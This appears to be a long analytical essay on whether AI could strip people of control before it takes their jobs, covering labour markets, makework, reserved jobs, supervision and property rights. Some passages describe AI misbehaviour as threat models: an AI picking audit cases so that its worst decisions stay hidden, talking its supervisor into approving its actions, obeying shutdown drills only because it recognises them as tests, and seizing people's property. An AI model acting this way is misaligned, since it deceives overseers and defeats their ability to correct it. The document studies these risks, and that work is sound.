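Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) uses hot dogs to explain why machines have rarely caused lasting unemployment. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten of each. When a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, some cooks switch to baking buns, and the same thirty units make fifteen of each. Machines would keep the cooks out of work only if they also made the buns and did whatever other work the cooks turned to.

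Karnofsky relies on the same point when he argues that AI might be able to do a scientist's job before it could replace every low-skilled worker. He lists work that displaced people might still find, such as interviewing neighbours for surveys, working on small picturesque farms, and producing training data for tasks that AI finds hard. These jobs could pay well because automation elsewhere would have made customers richer. AI that could do everything successful scientists and engineers do might lead to explosive growth, or even human extinction, without making anybody unemployable.

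Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2013. He gave a "moderately strong 'No'" to the question of whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment, because he expected AI to advance too quickly for that. He considered a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines slowly pass the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. Wages at first rise with the productivity of computers, and later fall as fast as computer prices. Yudkowsky thought there would be no time for this. Only advanced general AI could take over nearly all work, and he expected such an AI to improve itself far past the human level before it had pushed people out of the economy. The years that businesses take to adopt a new technology would not slow down an AI that was rewriting its own code.

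Yudkowsky has been only partly right so far. He did not expect programmers to gradually improve broad AI through the human range, which is roughly what they have been doing for years. But mass unemployment has not arrived, and AI has begun to speed up AI research, so things could still happen in the order he expected.

Karnofsky's argument is about what engineers will build first, and it leaves open who will control that machine. An AI that could replace every chemist might be obedient, or its owners might keep it in a few closely watched laboratories. People would lose control at that point only if the AI also had goals they did not intend, someone misused it, or it changed the world faster than governments could respond. The argument therefore makes a fairly convincing case that people could lose control before they lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

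If control did go first, unemployment could not have caused it, and the unemployment rate would have given no warning.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operators

Many economists expect the last human job to be a long way off, because businesses are slow to adopt new inventions. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Webb, an economist, gives the example of American telephone operators. An inventor produced an automatic exchange in 1892, but the number of human operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T was the country's largest employer. The last manual operator's job disappeared in about 1980.

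AT&T was a monopoly and could have moved faster, but converting an exchange had a high fixed cost wherever the exchange was. Suppose it cost $500,000 and an operator earned $10,000 a year. In a city exchange with 200 operators, the new equipment would pay for itself in three months. In a village with one operator, it would take fifty years. AT&T started with the big cities, and Webb thinks the last place it converted was a small island.

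Electricity and computers also spread slowly. Webb says each took about thirty years to reach half of its eventual users. Software and computer equipment made up almost none of America's capital in 1970, about 2 per cent in 1990 and 8 per cent in 2000. He also expects regulation to slow AI. Doctors and lawyers do some of the work AI is best at, and they have powerful professional bodies that help decide who may practise. When his interviewer suggested that AI might improve too quickly for these groups to keep up, he replied that a legislature can always pass a bill to block it.

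This is good evidence that some jobs will last for decades after a machine could do them. It is weaker evidence about control, because the date of the last human job depends on the employer slowest to automate, while control may depend on the most capable AI in the places that matter most. The operator on the island kept her job for decades but had no influence over the American telephone network.

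Slow adoption makes one route to losing control less likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as armies, ministries and companies hand their work to machines, and those institutions may be as slow to do this as AT&T was. Slow adoption would protect much less against an AI that seized power suddenly, since such an AI would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it.

AI policy writer Seb Krier, whose theme-park forecast Mowshowitz criticised, expects people and AI to keep working together for 10 to 20 years. He thinks AI may take 5 to 10 years to match people at everything, longer than the most enthusiastic forecasters expect. Robots have to catch up with software, products have to suit local laws and habits, and companies have to reorganise around the new tools. In his view, the partnership would end only when people got in the way, computing power was abundant, the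 bottlenecks had gone and nobody wanted anything that only a person could provide.

Mowshowitz accepts 10 to 20 years as plausible if AI does not start to improve itself rapidly, but he points out that this is well within most people's lifetimes. He also thinks Krier's conditions for the end are too strict. An engineer who checks an AI's building designs might catch one mistake in every thousand checks, which saves $5,000. If each check costs $10 in wages and delay, the thousand checks cost $10,000, so the builder saves money by dismissing the engineer, even though the engineer still knows something the AI doesn't.

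Mowshowitz expects the second half of the period to be much worse for workers than the first. People who lose a job can move to a new one only if AI cannot already do it, and he expects such jobs to run out. Unemployment would rise steadily, and workers would lose bargaining power well before the last job disappeared. His argument is stronger than Krier's, because Krier's conditions describe the end of all human work, and the labour market could become very bad long before that. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse while people still do about a sixth of the tasks.

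### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The path could be much shorter than Krier's 10 to 20 years if AI took over the work of improving AI. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to see how far this had gone. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself. METR considers that percentage very uncertain too.

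The doubling shows up in Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up.

A lasting change of this size would matter less than one that kept compounding. If AI needed ten more years at the old pace to reach some level of ability, it would need five at twice the pace. But if the pace then doubled each year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, AI would need only about two and a half years. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

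There are good reasons to be careful with the figure. Well-specified tasks have answers that are easy to check, but much paid work does not. A head teacher deciding whether to exclude a pupil, for example, has no answer key. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers told it of signs that this might change soon.

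Workers' own reports of their speed are weaker evidence. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because one person's speedup can differ from the company's. In a separate survey in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (going by the median answers) and had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

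Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence from Anthropic. The company had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. There is some reason to trust METR, since it takes no payment for its evaluations and has contradicted the company before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

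By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It said about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both reports may be right, since the companies could be using AI differently or measuring different things. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, but that its unreleased models rule this out.

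"RSI" in his title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude, the company's AI, would lead its internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation of that research was plausible by the end of that year. If that happened, AI would be doing the work of AI researchers while most nurses and electricians still had jobs, which is close to the order Karnofsky described. But both forecasts extend a trend only about a year old.

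Another measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks it can finish, which METR judges by how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's update of early 2026, this length had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in the original estimate. AI would go from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month in about 15 months at the faster rate, or about two and a half years at the slower one. The post discusses a possible return to the slower rate by the end of 2026.

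Long tasks in a test can still be easier than ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research and found that none completed any task to the standard it expects of its staff. This result counts against the shortest forecasts more than a low score in plumbing would, since Karnofsky expects AI to take over research early.

Even if AI could do all of that research, progress might not explode. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and put it back together. For example, if a project takes one team 12 months, and three of those months go to steps that must be done in order, adding researchers could not cut it below three months unless they also made those steps faster. AI researchers may think much faster than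 people do, but that alone would not shorten a training run or a chemical reaction.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) likewise assume in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that physical tasks hold research back. In their model, AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even when AI advances very quickly. They call this a probable lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are worried about those feedbacks, so the model's result cannot refute their argument.

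### What has happened to jobs so far

The labour market has been calm compared with the pace inside the laboratories. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects in national economic data as "relatively muted", even though AI use has grown a lot. They suggest that the effects may remain small, or that this may be the very beginning of a much larger change.

Their own scenarios suggest why we can't yet tell from employment figures which explanation is right. In the modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so we should expect a quiet labour market in 2026 in either case.

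Even in the extreme scenario, AI is far from taking the last human job. In 2030 people still do more than half of today's cognitive work and all the physical work they would have done without AI. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, but everyone else earns 34 per cent more, because a much richer economy still needs builders and electricians. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics, which would hurt the workers who do best in their model.

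The public expects something in between. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it, then fed the median answers into the model. The result was an economy about 8 per cent larger by 2030 than without AI, with about 4 per cent fewer cognitive jobs. That would seriously disrupt the lives of the people affected, but it would be far from the end of human work.

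AI seems to be replacing some work between colleagues before it replaces whole jobs. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. If a manager stops sending slides to a freelance designer, the designer has less work even though nobody was dismissed, and the unemployment rate may not reflect the loss.

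Epoch AI's estimates of supply and price suggest that cognitive work could change quickly once AI became good enough. It calculates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Because an agent can run for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works, the agents using the most advanced models could work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 170 million workers of all kinds. These agents would not yet be able to do everything those workers do, and they could not do physical work such as lifting patients. But a shortage of chips would probably not protect office workers for long.

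The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the prices of electricity, computing power, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so fast. At that rate, an AI that could do an accountant's job at a thousand times the accountant's cost would become cheaper than the accountant in less than three years. The price estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and an accounting firm would also have to pay to reorganise its work and answer for any mistakes. Still, replacing the accountant is very different from automating the village telephone exchange, where AT&T had to replace the equipment in a particular building to save one salary. Robots are more like the exchange, since somebody has to build and install each one.

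Office jobs could therefore disappear in a few years while many physical jobs lasted for decades. If that happened, the date of the last human job would be a poor indicator of when most people lost their bargaining power or when AI became dangerous.

### Five years or a century

How quickly people lose economic weight depends mainly on how much faster other income grows than wages. Suppose a country's income is 100 units, of which 60 are wages, and that wages stay the same while the other 40 units double every year. After five years the other income has reached 1,280 units and the total is 1,340, so the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 4.5. This can happen without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If the other income grew by 3 per cent a year instead, the same fall would take 117 years.

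In the fast case, higher wages would make little difference to workers' share of the country's income. If pay rose by 10 per cent a year, workers would earn 61 per cent more after five years, but their share would still drop to 7 per cent.

No national economy has come close to growing this fast, and the doubling is only an illustration. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario lies between the two cases. By 2030 the economy is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, but the labour share has fallen to 45 per cent, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. If their total pay then stayed the same while the economy kept growing by 15 per cent a year, the labour share would reach 4.5 per cent in about 2047.

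A fast fall in the labour share would leave institutions little time to adapt, though even a fast fall would not by itself take control away from people. If the fall took 117 years, Americans would vote in about thirty presidential elections and could correct many bad decisions. In the fast case, the labour share would fall from 60 per cent to less than 9 within a single presidential term.

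## Whether makework could keep people in control

A government that saw workers' share of income falling this fast might try to keep people employed. It could create makework, paying people for work that nobody needs or that a machine could do more cheaply. It could reserve some jobs for people by law, as it already reserves surgery for licensed doctors. Or it could employ people to supervise AI, which is real work as long as the supervisors understand what the AI is doing and can block it. Any of these would keep the unemployment rate down, but some would do much more than others to keep people in control.

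### What a guaranteed job gives people

The argument for makework is that people lose more than money when they lose a job. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Great Depression, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the families who had depended on it. She later wrote that people need to structure their time, mix with others, take part in something useful and have a recognised place in society. A job provides all of these. Other research from the Depression suggested that unemployment makes people apathetic more often than rebellious. Makework could therefore indirectly help people stay in control, since those who have given up are unlikely to defend their rights.

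In 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) paired the first 62 people by age, schooling, health and work history. They randomly chose one member of each pair to start first, and the other started four months later. The jobs included carpentry, gardening, childcare and repairs to the local museum, and paid at least the minimum wage for the trade, about €1,500 a month. Nobody turned a job down, although they could have done so without penalty.

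In early 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members' incomes averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group scored 0.75 for social recognition and the waiting group 0.62. Daily structure and shared purpose also seemed to improve, but those differences could be due to chance, and people's view of their own social status did not improve. Only about 40 people answered most of the questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gains largely lasted into later years. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise, which suggests that the scheme did not take jobs from others.

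The 2026 version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, accepted by an economics journal, estimates a cost of €237 and an income gain of €102 per participant per month. The state could have more than doubled that gain by giving participants the €237 directly, so the scheme was worth the money only if recognition and company are worth a good deal. Kasy and Lehner think they are, at least for people who have been out of work for years. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), they recommend guaranteed jobs for that group and a basic income for everyone.

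The trial is good evidence that a guaranteed job can make unemployed people better off. It is much weaker evidence about makework after full automation, because the work in Marienthal was useful. The museum needed repairs that no machine could do. A carpenter who knew that a machine could do the same repairs overnight for a few cents might feel less appreciated. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) studied a second Austrian scheme, a temporary job guarantee for older people, and found that the gains came from people moving to new firms and industries. After full automation, few firms would have any reason to hire them. Neither study measured whether participants gained any influence over anyone.

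### Reserving the jobs that carry power

New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, which keeps petrol station attendants in work but gives them no say in running the state. Whittlestone instead suggests working out which jobs people should keep so that humanity as a whole retains important kinds of power, for example in politics, the economy and infrastructure. She notes that this makes less sense if the concern is the harm unemployment does to individuals, since a cook who loses her job suffers as much as a judge who loses his. But voters might be more willing to ban some automation if they believed that human control was at stake.

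America's troops, together with its 800,000 police officers and 30,000 judges, make up little more than 1 per cent of the country's workforce. If all these jobs were reserved for people, a ruler would still need humans to arrest, sentence or shoot anyone.

Several American states now require a person to make particular decisions. A 2025 Virginia law requires people to make decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, whatever a computer recommends. Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals, not AI, to make therapy decisions. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified clinician may deny coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary, and a similar law took effect in Arizona in 2026. These health care laws mainly protect patients, while Virginia's is the closest to Whittlestone's idea because a judge who refuses to jail someone limits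 what the state can do.

People can also give a legally required signature with almost no thought. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, those doctors exercised almost no judgement in jobs that the law reserved for them. California's law tries to prevent this by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's own medical history, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether a reviewer had done so.

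Critch would protect whole industries instead of particular jobs. A hospital company earns money only while it has living patients, so it has a commercial reason to lobby against anything that might poison or starve them, whereas a company that makes mining robots does not. Critch wants the world to agree permanently to favour industries that serve people, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. He also wants these industries to gain enough from AI over about five years to keep pace with industries that serve machines. He calls this aim regulatory capture by humanity, meaning that people would bend the rules in their own favour, as powerful industries do now. AI could run the whole hospital under this plan, as long as the customers were human.

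When a reader asked how people could keep such influence with no economic, political or military power, Critch agreed that they could not and said they would have to keep some of that power. He said they still have some in health care because they are the final customers. But patients are customers only if they can pay. If nearly all income went to machines, a hospital company might earn more by selling its land to a data centre. Critch's industries could help people defend power they still had, but would probably not help them much after they lost it.

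### Supervising the machines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people's work to shift towards controlling AI without any need for makework. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs were once manual labour, and factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more people will likewise specify what AI should do and check that it does it. They expect companies to pay for this mostly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

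Radiology offers some support so far. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since then, according to Prospect. This shows that good AI tools can increase demand for the people who use them, but we can't infer from it what will happen once the tools no longer need correcting.

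Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, and limits on what each system can touch to having a person approve every action an AI takes. They expect that such a person would usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win. If an AI made 2,000 loan decisions a day, a person who had to approve them all in eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each, while an auditor who examined only 20 would have 24 minutes for each.

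If the AI chose the 20 cases, it could hide its worst decisions. If the supervisor picked them at random and 1 per cent of the decisions were bad, she would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a bad one on any given day and an 87 per cent chance over ten days. That is good enough for loans, which a bank can correct later, but it would be useless for a missile launch or a coup, because people might be unable to check any more decisions after the first bad one.

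The larger disagreement is about how far AI will surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they think few real tasks resemble chess, and predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, full automation will not arrive and supervisors will keep doing useful work. Grace assumes AI will be much better than trained people at this kind of persuasion, in which case it might talk its supervisor into approving its actions.

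### What a strike would cost

One way to test whether a job gives people power is to ask what would happen if everyone doing it stopped. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the strike could cost the economy up to $4.5 billion a day, or $100,000 per striker. The union won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and the contract it ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment on the docks until 2030.

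Suppose that a government pays a million people $100 a day each to tend public gardens, and that machines could do each person's work for $5 a day. If the gardeners went on strike, the government could send in the machines and save $95 million a day, and it might decide not to take the gardeners back.

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that even if people still had jobs after AGI, nothing vital would depend on their work, so they could not withdraw their consent from a government by refusing to do it. Leicht points out that workers would lose leverage even if they kept their jobs, as those jobs came to matter less. The loss would affect more than wages. In *Strikes and the Struggle for Democracy*, Cornell and Dukes (2025) find that where governments restrict the right to strike, ordinary citizens are less able to defend democratic institutions. Even if people kept that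 right, it would be of little use if nobody noticed when they stopped working.

Workers in unnecessary jobs can sometimes rely on the bargaining power of workers in necessary ones. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to shovel coal, and American unions kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades because a dispute over their jobs could stop the trains. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitrators, who ruled that the railways could do without about 90 per cent of the firemen on freight and yard engines. After full automation, no workers would be necessary, so there would be no such bargaining power to rely on.

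Guaranteed jobs give workers some leverage today. As Economics for Inclusive Prosperity explains, workers don't have to put up with a bad employer if they can get a decent public job, so private employers have to match it. A waitress can threaten to leave because the restaurant needs somebody to carry the plates. If a robot could carry them for less, the owner would have no reason to keep her.

Some unions and researchers therefore want workers to bargain while employers still need them. The TUC, Britain's union federation, titled an article *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now*. But the law professor Cynthia Estlund argues that automation has already weakened American workers' bargaining position, according to The Regulatory Review. She wants states to write rules for each industry together with its workers. The British think tank IPPR proposes in *Strike while AI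 is hot* that employers be required to tell their staff about AI and consult them before introducing it.

Dockworkers' experience shows how much workers can gain by bargaining early. According to Fortune (2023), a generation or more ago a strong dockers' union made shipping companies share the profits from new machinery by paying for early retirement, job security, higher wages and a 35-hour week. But a union must still be able to enforce such an agreement years later, when the employer may no longer need any of its members. A court could enforce workers' rights for them. OnLabor argues, for instance, that an employer who permanently brought in AI to punish strikers would violate an international convention on the right to organise. Workers would then depend on the court, because they would have lost most of their bargaining power.

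### Falling behind those who automate

Makework lasts only as long as somebody pays for it. The Marienthal scheme had a budget of €7.4 million and ended in 2024. Competition would give governments and companies another reason to stop paying. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One automates everything and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other insists on human workers and grows by 10 per cent. The first economy would be about five times as large as the second after ten years, and 28 times as large after twenty.

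How far a country fell behind its rivals would depend on which jobs it protected. Paying people to tend gardens might cost little more than paying them a basic income, and no factory would have to wait for them. If the scheme took some money away from investment and cut annual growth from 30 per cent to 27, a rival economy that started at the same size and kept growing at 30 per cent would be only about a quarter larger after ten years. A rule that a person must approve every chip design would slow growth much more, because the machines would stand idle until somebody had read the plans.

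The cheapest jobs to protect are therefore often the ones that give people no power. Judges may be an exception, since they hold power and factories don't have to wait while a court decides whether to send someone to prison. The ability to refuse orders matters most in armies, but soldiers' jobs would probably be harder to protect, because an army that waited for human officers could lose to one that didn't.

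A country that falls behind in economic growth does not necessarily lose control of its own affairs. Canada has remained independent for generations beside an economy roughly ten times as large, partly because the United States has usually preferred trade to conquest. A country run by machines might have different preferences.

Law can also stop competitors from forcing one another to lower their standards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines, careless companies undercut careful ones until regulation made the careless ones pay for the harm they did. A regulator could similarly fine any bank that let AI make loans without human supervision. This reply is strong where one government has authority over all the competitors. But no regulator can fine a country, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their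 analysis.

Between countries, treaties take the place of regulation. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is a reserved job in Whittlestone's sense, and the agreement shows that rivals can agree to reserve one. But this was an easy case, since neither country would grow faster by handing the decision to a machine and both have good reason to fear a mistake. A treaty requiring human soldiers would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors could count the officers at a base but could not easily tell whether the officers read the orders they signed.

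Voters might insist on human workers even at some cost. New Jersey's rule that attendants must pump petrol has lasted more than 75 years, although Oregon dropped a similar one in 2023. But drivers barely notice the cost of an attendant. If a neighbouring country dropped its rules and its incomes rose fivefold as a result, many voters would want to drop theirs too. They would be more likely to keep their rules if they had seen the neighbour lose control of its machines, but by then it might be too late for both countries.

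### Whether supervision is the last human job

The business researchers Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar predict that the last human job will be to tell AI what people want. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, they argue that machines will eventually do everything else, including surgery, plumbing and legal work, but will still need people to try things out and report how they feel. Once a computer understood people completely, it could do any task people can do, and this job would disappear too.

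If the last job were supervision, losing that job would mean losing control, and the short-path argument would be true by definition. It would also be much less informative. The argument is meant to establish what happens after machines take over ordinary work, and a definition can't settle whether people would find it harder to keep human supervisors once machines had replaced bakers, drivers and accountants.

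The job that Tuncdogan and Acar describe is giving feedback, which is not really supervision because it doesn't include the power to stop the machines. A diner can fill in a comment card about the soup, but only someone like a health inspector can close the kitchen. People might give feedback for decades to machines they could not stop. They might also lose the feedback job to a machine that knew their tastes perfectly but still stopped whenever they told it to.

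Supervision also doesn't have to be a paid job. Shareholders can dismiss a company's managers, and voters can dismiss a government, without being paid for it. If machines did all the routine checking and reported honestly, people could stop employing human inspectors and keep the final say. It is at least as plausible that people would lose control well before they lost the last job, because inspectors could keep their salaries for years after they had stopped understanding what they signed.

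A machine can replace a baker by making better and cheaper bread. Supervision is different, because a machine that makes better decisions than a parliament still does not give people control over those decisions. If people want control for its own sake, they have a reason to keep supervising even when a machine would do it better.

A government that kept people on to supervise AI would need to know whether they were still doing it. Airlines test whether pilots can handle an engine failure by staging one in a simulator. Similarly, a government could plant bad decisions among an AI's real ones and count how many its supervisors caught. It could also occasionally order a system to shut down and see whether it did. Failing such a drill would be a clear warning, but passing would be less conclusive, because an AI hiding its real goals would have good reason to obey an order it recognised as a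 test.

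## Whether people could keep resources, property and votes

Even if people kept the final say over their machines, they could become unable to afford food, housing and heating without anyone breaking a law. Data centres and farms both use land, electricity and metal. If a data centre company and a farmer want the same field, the owner will usually sell to whoever pays more. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might use such resources more efficiently than people do, and so push prices up until many people could no longer buy necessities. At the same time, entertainment and other goods that mostly take thinking to produce could become very cheap.

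Suppose Maria has a fixed income of $20,000 a year and spends $8,000 of it on food, rent and energy. If the price of these necessities doubles every two years, they will cost $16,000 after two years and more than her whole income about eight months later. Suppose also that machines cut the price of everything else by 90 per cent over the same two years. The $4,000 she has left then buys as much as $40,000 did at the start, so she can afford more films and gadgets than before, even though she will soon be unable to pay for necessities.

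A pension that rises with average prices might not help her. Necessities made up 40 per cent of her original budget. If they double in price while everything else becomes 90 per cent cheaper, the cost of that budget falls by 14 per cent, so her pension would not go up. A government could link pensions to the price of food and rent instead, but it would have to pay for the increase.

Her neighbour Tom also starts with $20,000, but half of it is rent from a field he owns. If rents rise as fast as the price of necessities, Tom gains from the price increases that ruin Maria. After four years he has $50,000, and necessities cost $32,000.

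Owning land does not guarantee a share of new wealth, though. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud says that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. But aristocrats who had coal under their fields or owned houses in London did very well, and the Dukes of Westminster are still among Britain's richest people. Many who lived on farm rents became poorer after cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. Tom would likewise do well only if his particular field were useful to the machines or to the people they displaced.

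Prices that double every two years are also an extreme case. If the price of necessities rose by 7 per cent a year, Maria would have more than thirteen years before they cost her whole income, and voters would have several elections to respond. Duvenaud expects the shortages to come late. He thinks people might enjoy luxury apartments and cheap services for a long time, until the machine economy has doubled enough times to run short of land or power. In Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, the formula with a fixed supply of land also implies that the squeeze gets worse as the economy grows.

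### Phones and data centres in 2026

Memory chips are an early example of AI companies outbidding ordinary buyers. The market researcher IDC, cited in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026), found that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026. It also expected manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. This hurts the poorest buyers most, because they have no cheaper phone to switch to.

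But chipmakers can increase the supply of chips by building more factories, while the supply of land is fixed. People can also keep an old phone for another year, but they can't put off buying food. And the companies buying the chips are run by people and serve more than a billion human users, many of whom would rather have the AI than a cheaper phone. The chip shortage shows that AI can raise the price of something people want, but not that machines have begun to outbid people for necessities.

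Voters can sometimes overrule the highest bidder. In November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (*Revolting Against Data Centers*, Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

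These votes are better evidence about control than the phone prices, because the companies had plenty of money and still lost. However, a company that loses in one town can build in the next, or in another country. A few dozen local bans will have little effect on the world price of energy or chips. The bans also work only because courts and police would make companies obey them.

### Taking instead of buying

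An owner who has enough land to live on could refuse to sell. Duvenaud imagines a family living comfortably on its own acre until the society around it comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the energy this takes could instead run millions of virtual beings. High land prices don't hurt the family, since it isn't buying, but it still needs everyone else to accept that it owns the acre.

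Some AI-risk researchers expect superhuman AI to ignore people's property claims. People would own almost everything at first, and many would refuse to sell what the AI wanted. Buying is also slow. If a solar farm needs land from 500 families, any one of them can hold out for an enormous price. Governments deal with this through compulsory purchase, which forces owners to sell at the market price. An AI with a large enough advantage could take what it wanted without paying, and it would also avoid having to keep the planet habitable for people.

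Others think that even a much stronger AI would want the law to be stable. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. On this view, people's property could be safe even if they held a minority of the world's wealth, because the AI systems that owned the rest would rely on the same courts.

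The fullest argument of this kind is in *The case for AI property rights* by Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that Barnett and his co-authors run. Alaska's wealth, leaving out federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because taking it would make everyone else wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He expects AI systems that owned property to reason the same way about people, even if people did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

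His main example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized peasants' grain. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause. A more serious problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. After full automation, taking people's property would not stop production, because people would not be producing anything.

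In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the podcaster Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could clearly distinguish owners who do something useful from owners who don't, and take property only from the second group. Assadi replied that the weaker AI systems would expect to become obsolete too, while still owning whatever they had saved. If useless owners lost their property, these systems would be the next to lose theirs. Continual upgrades might keep old AI systems useful forever, but Assadi asked why people could not then be upgraded as well.

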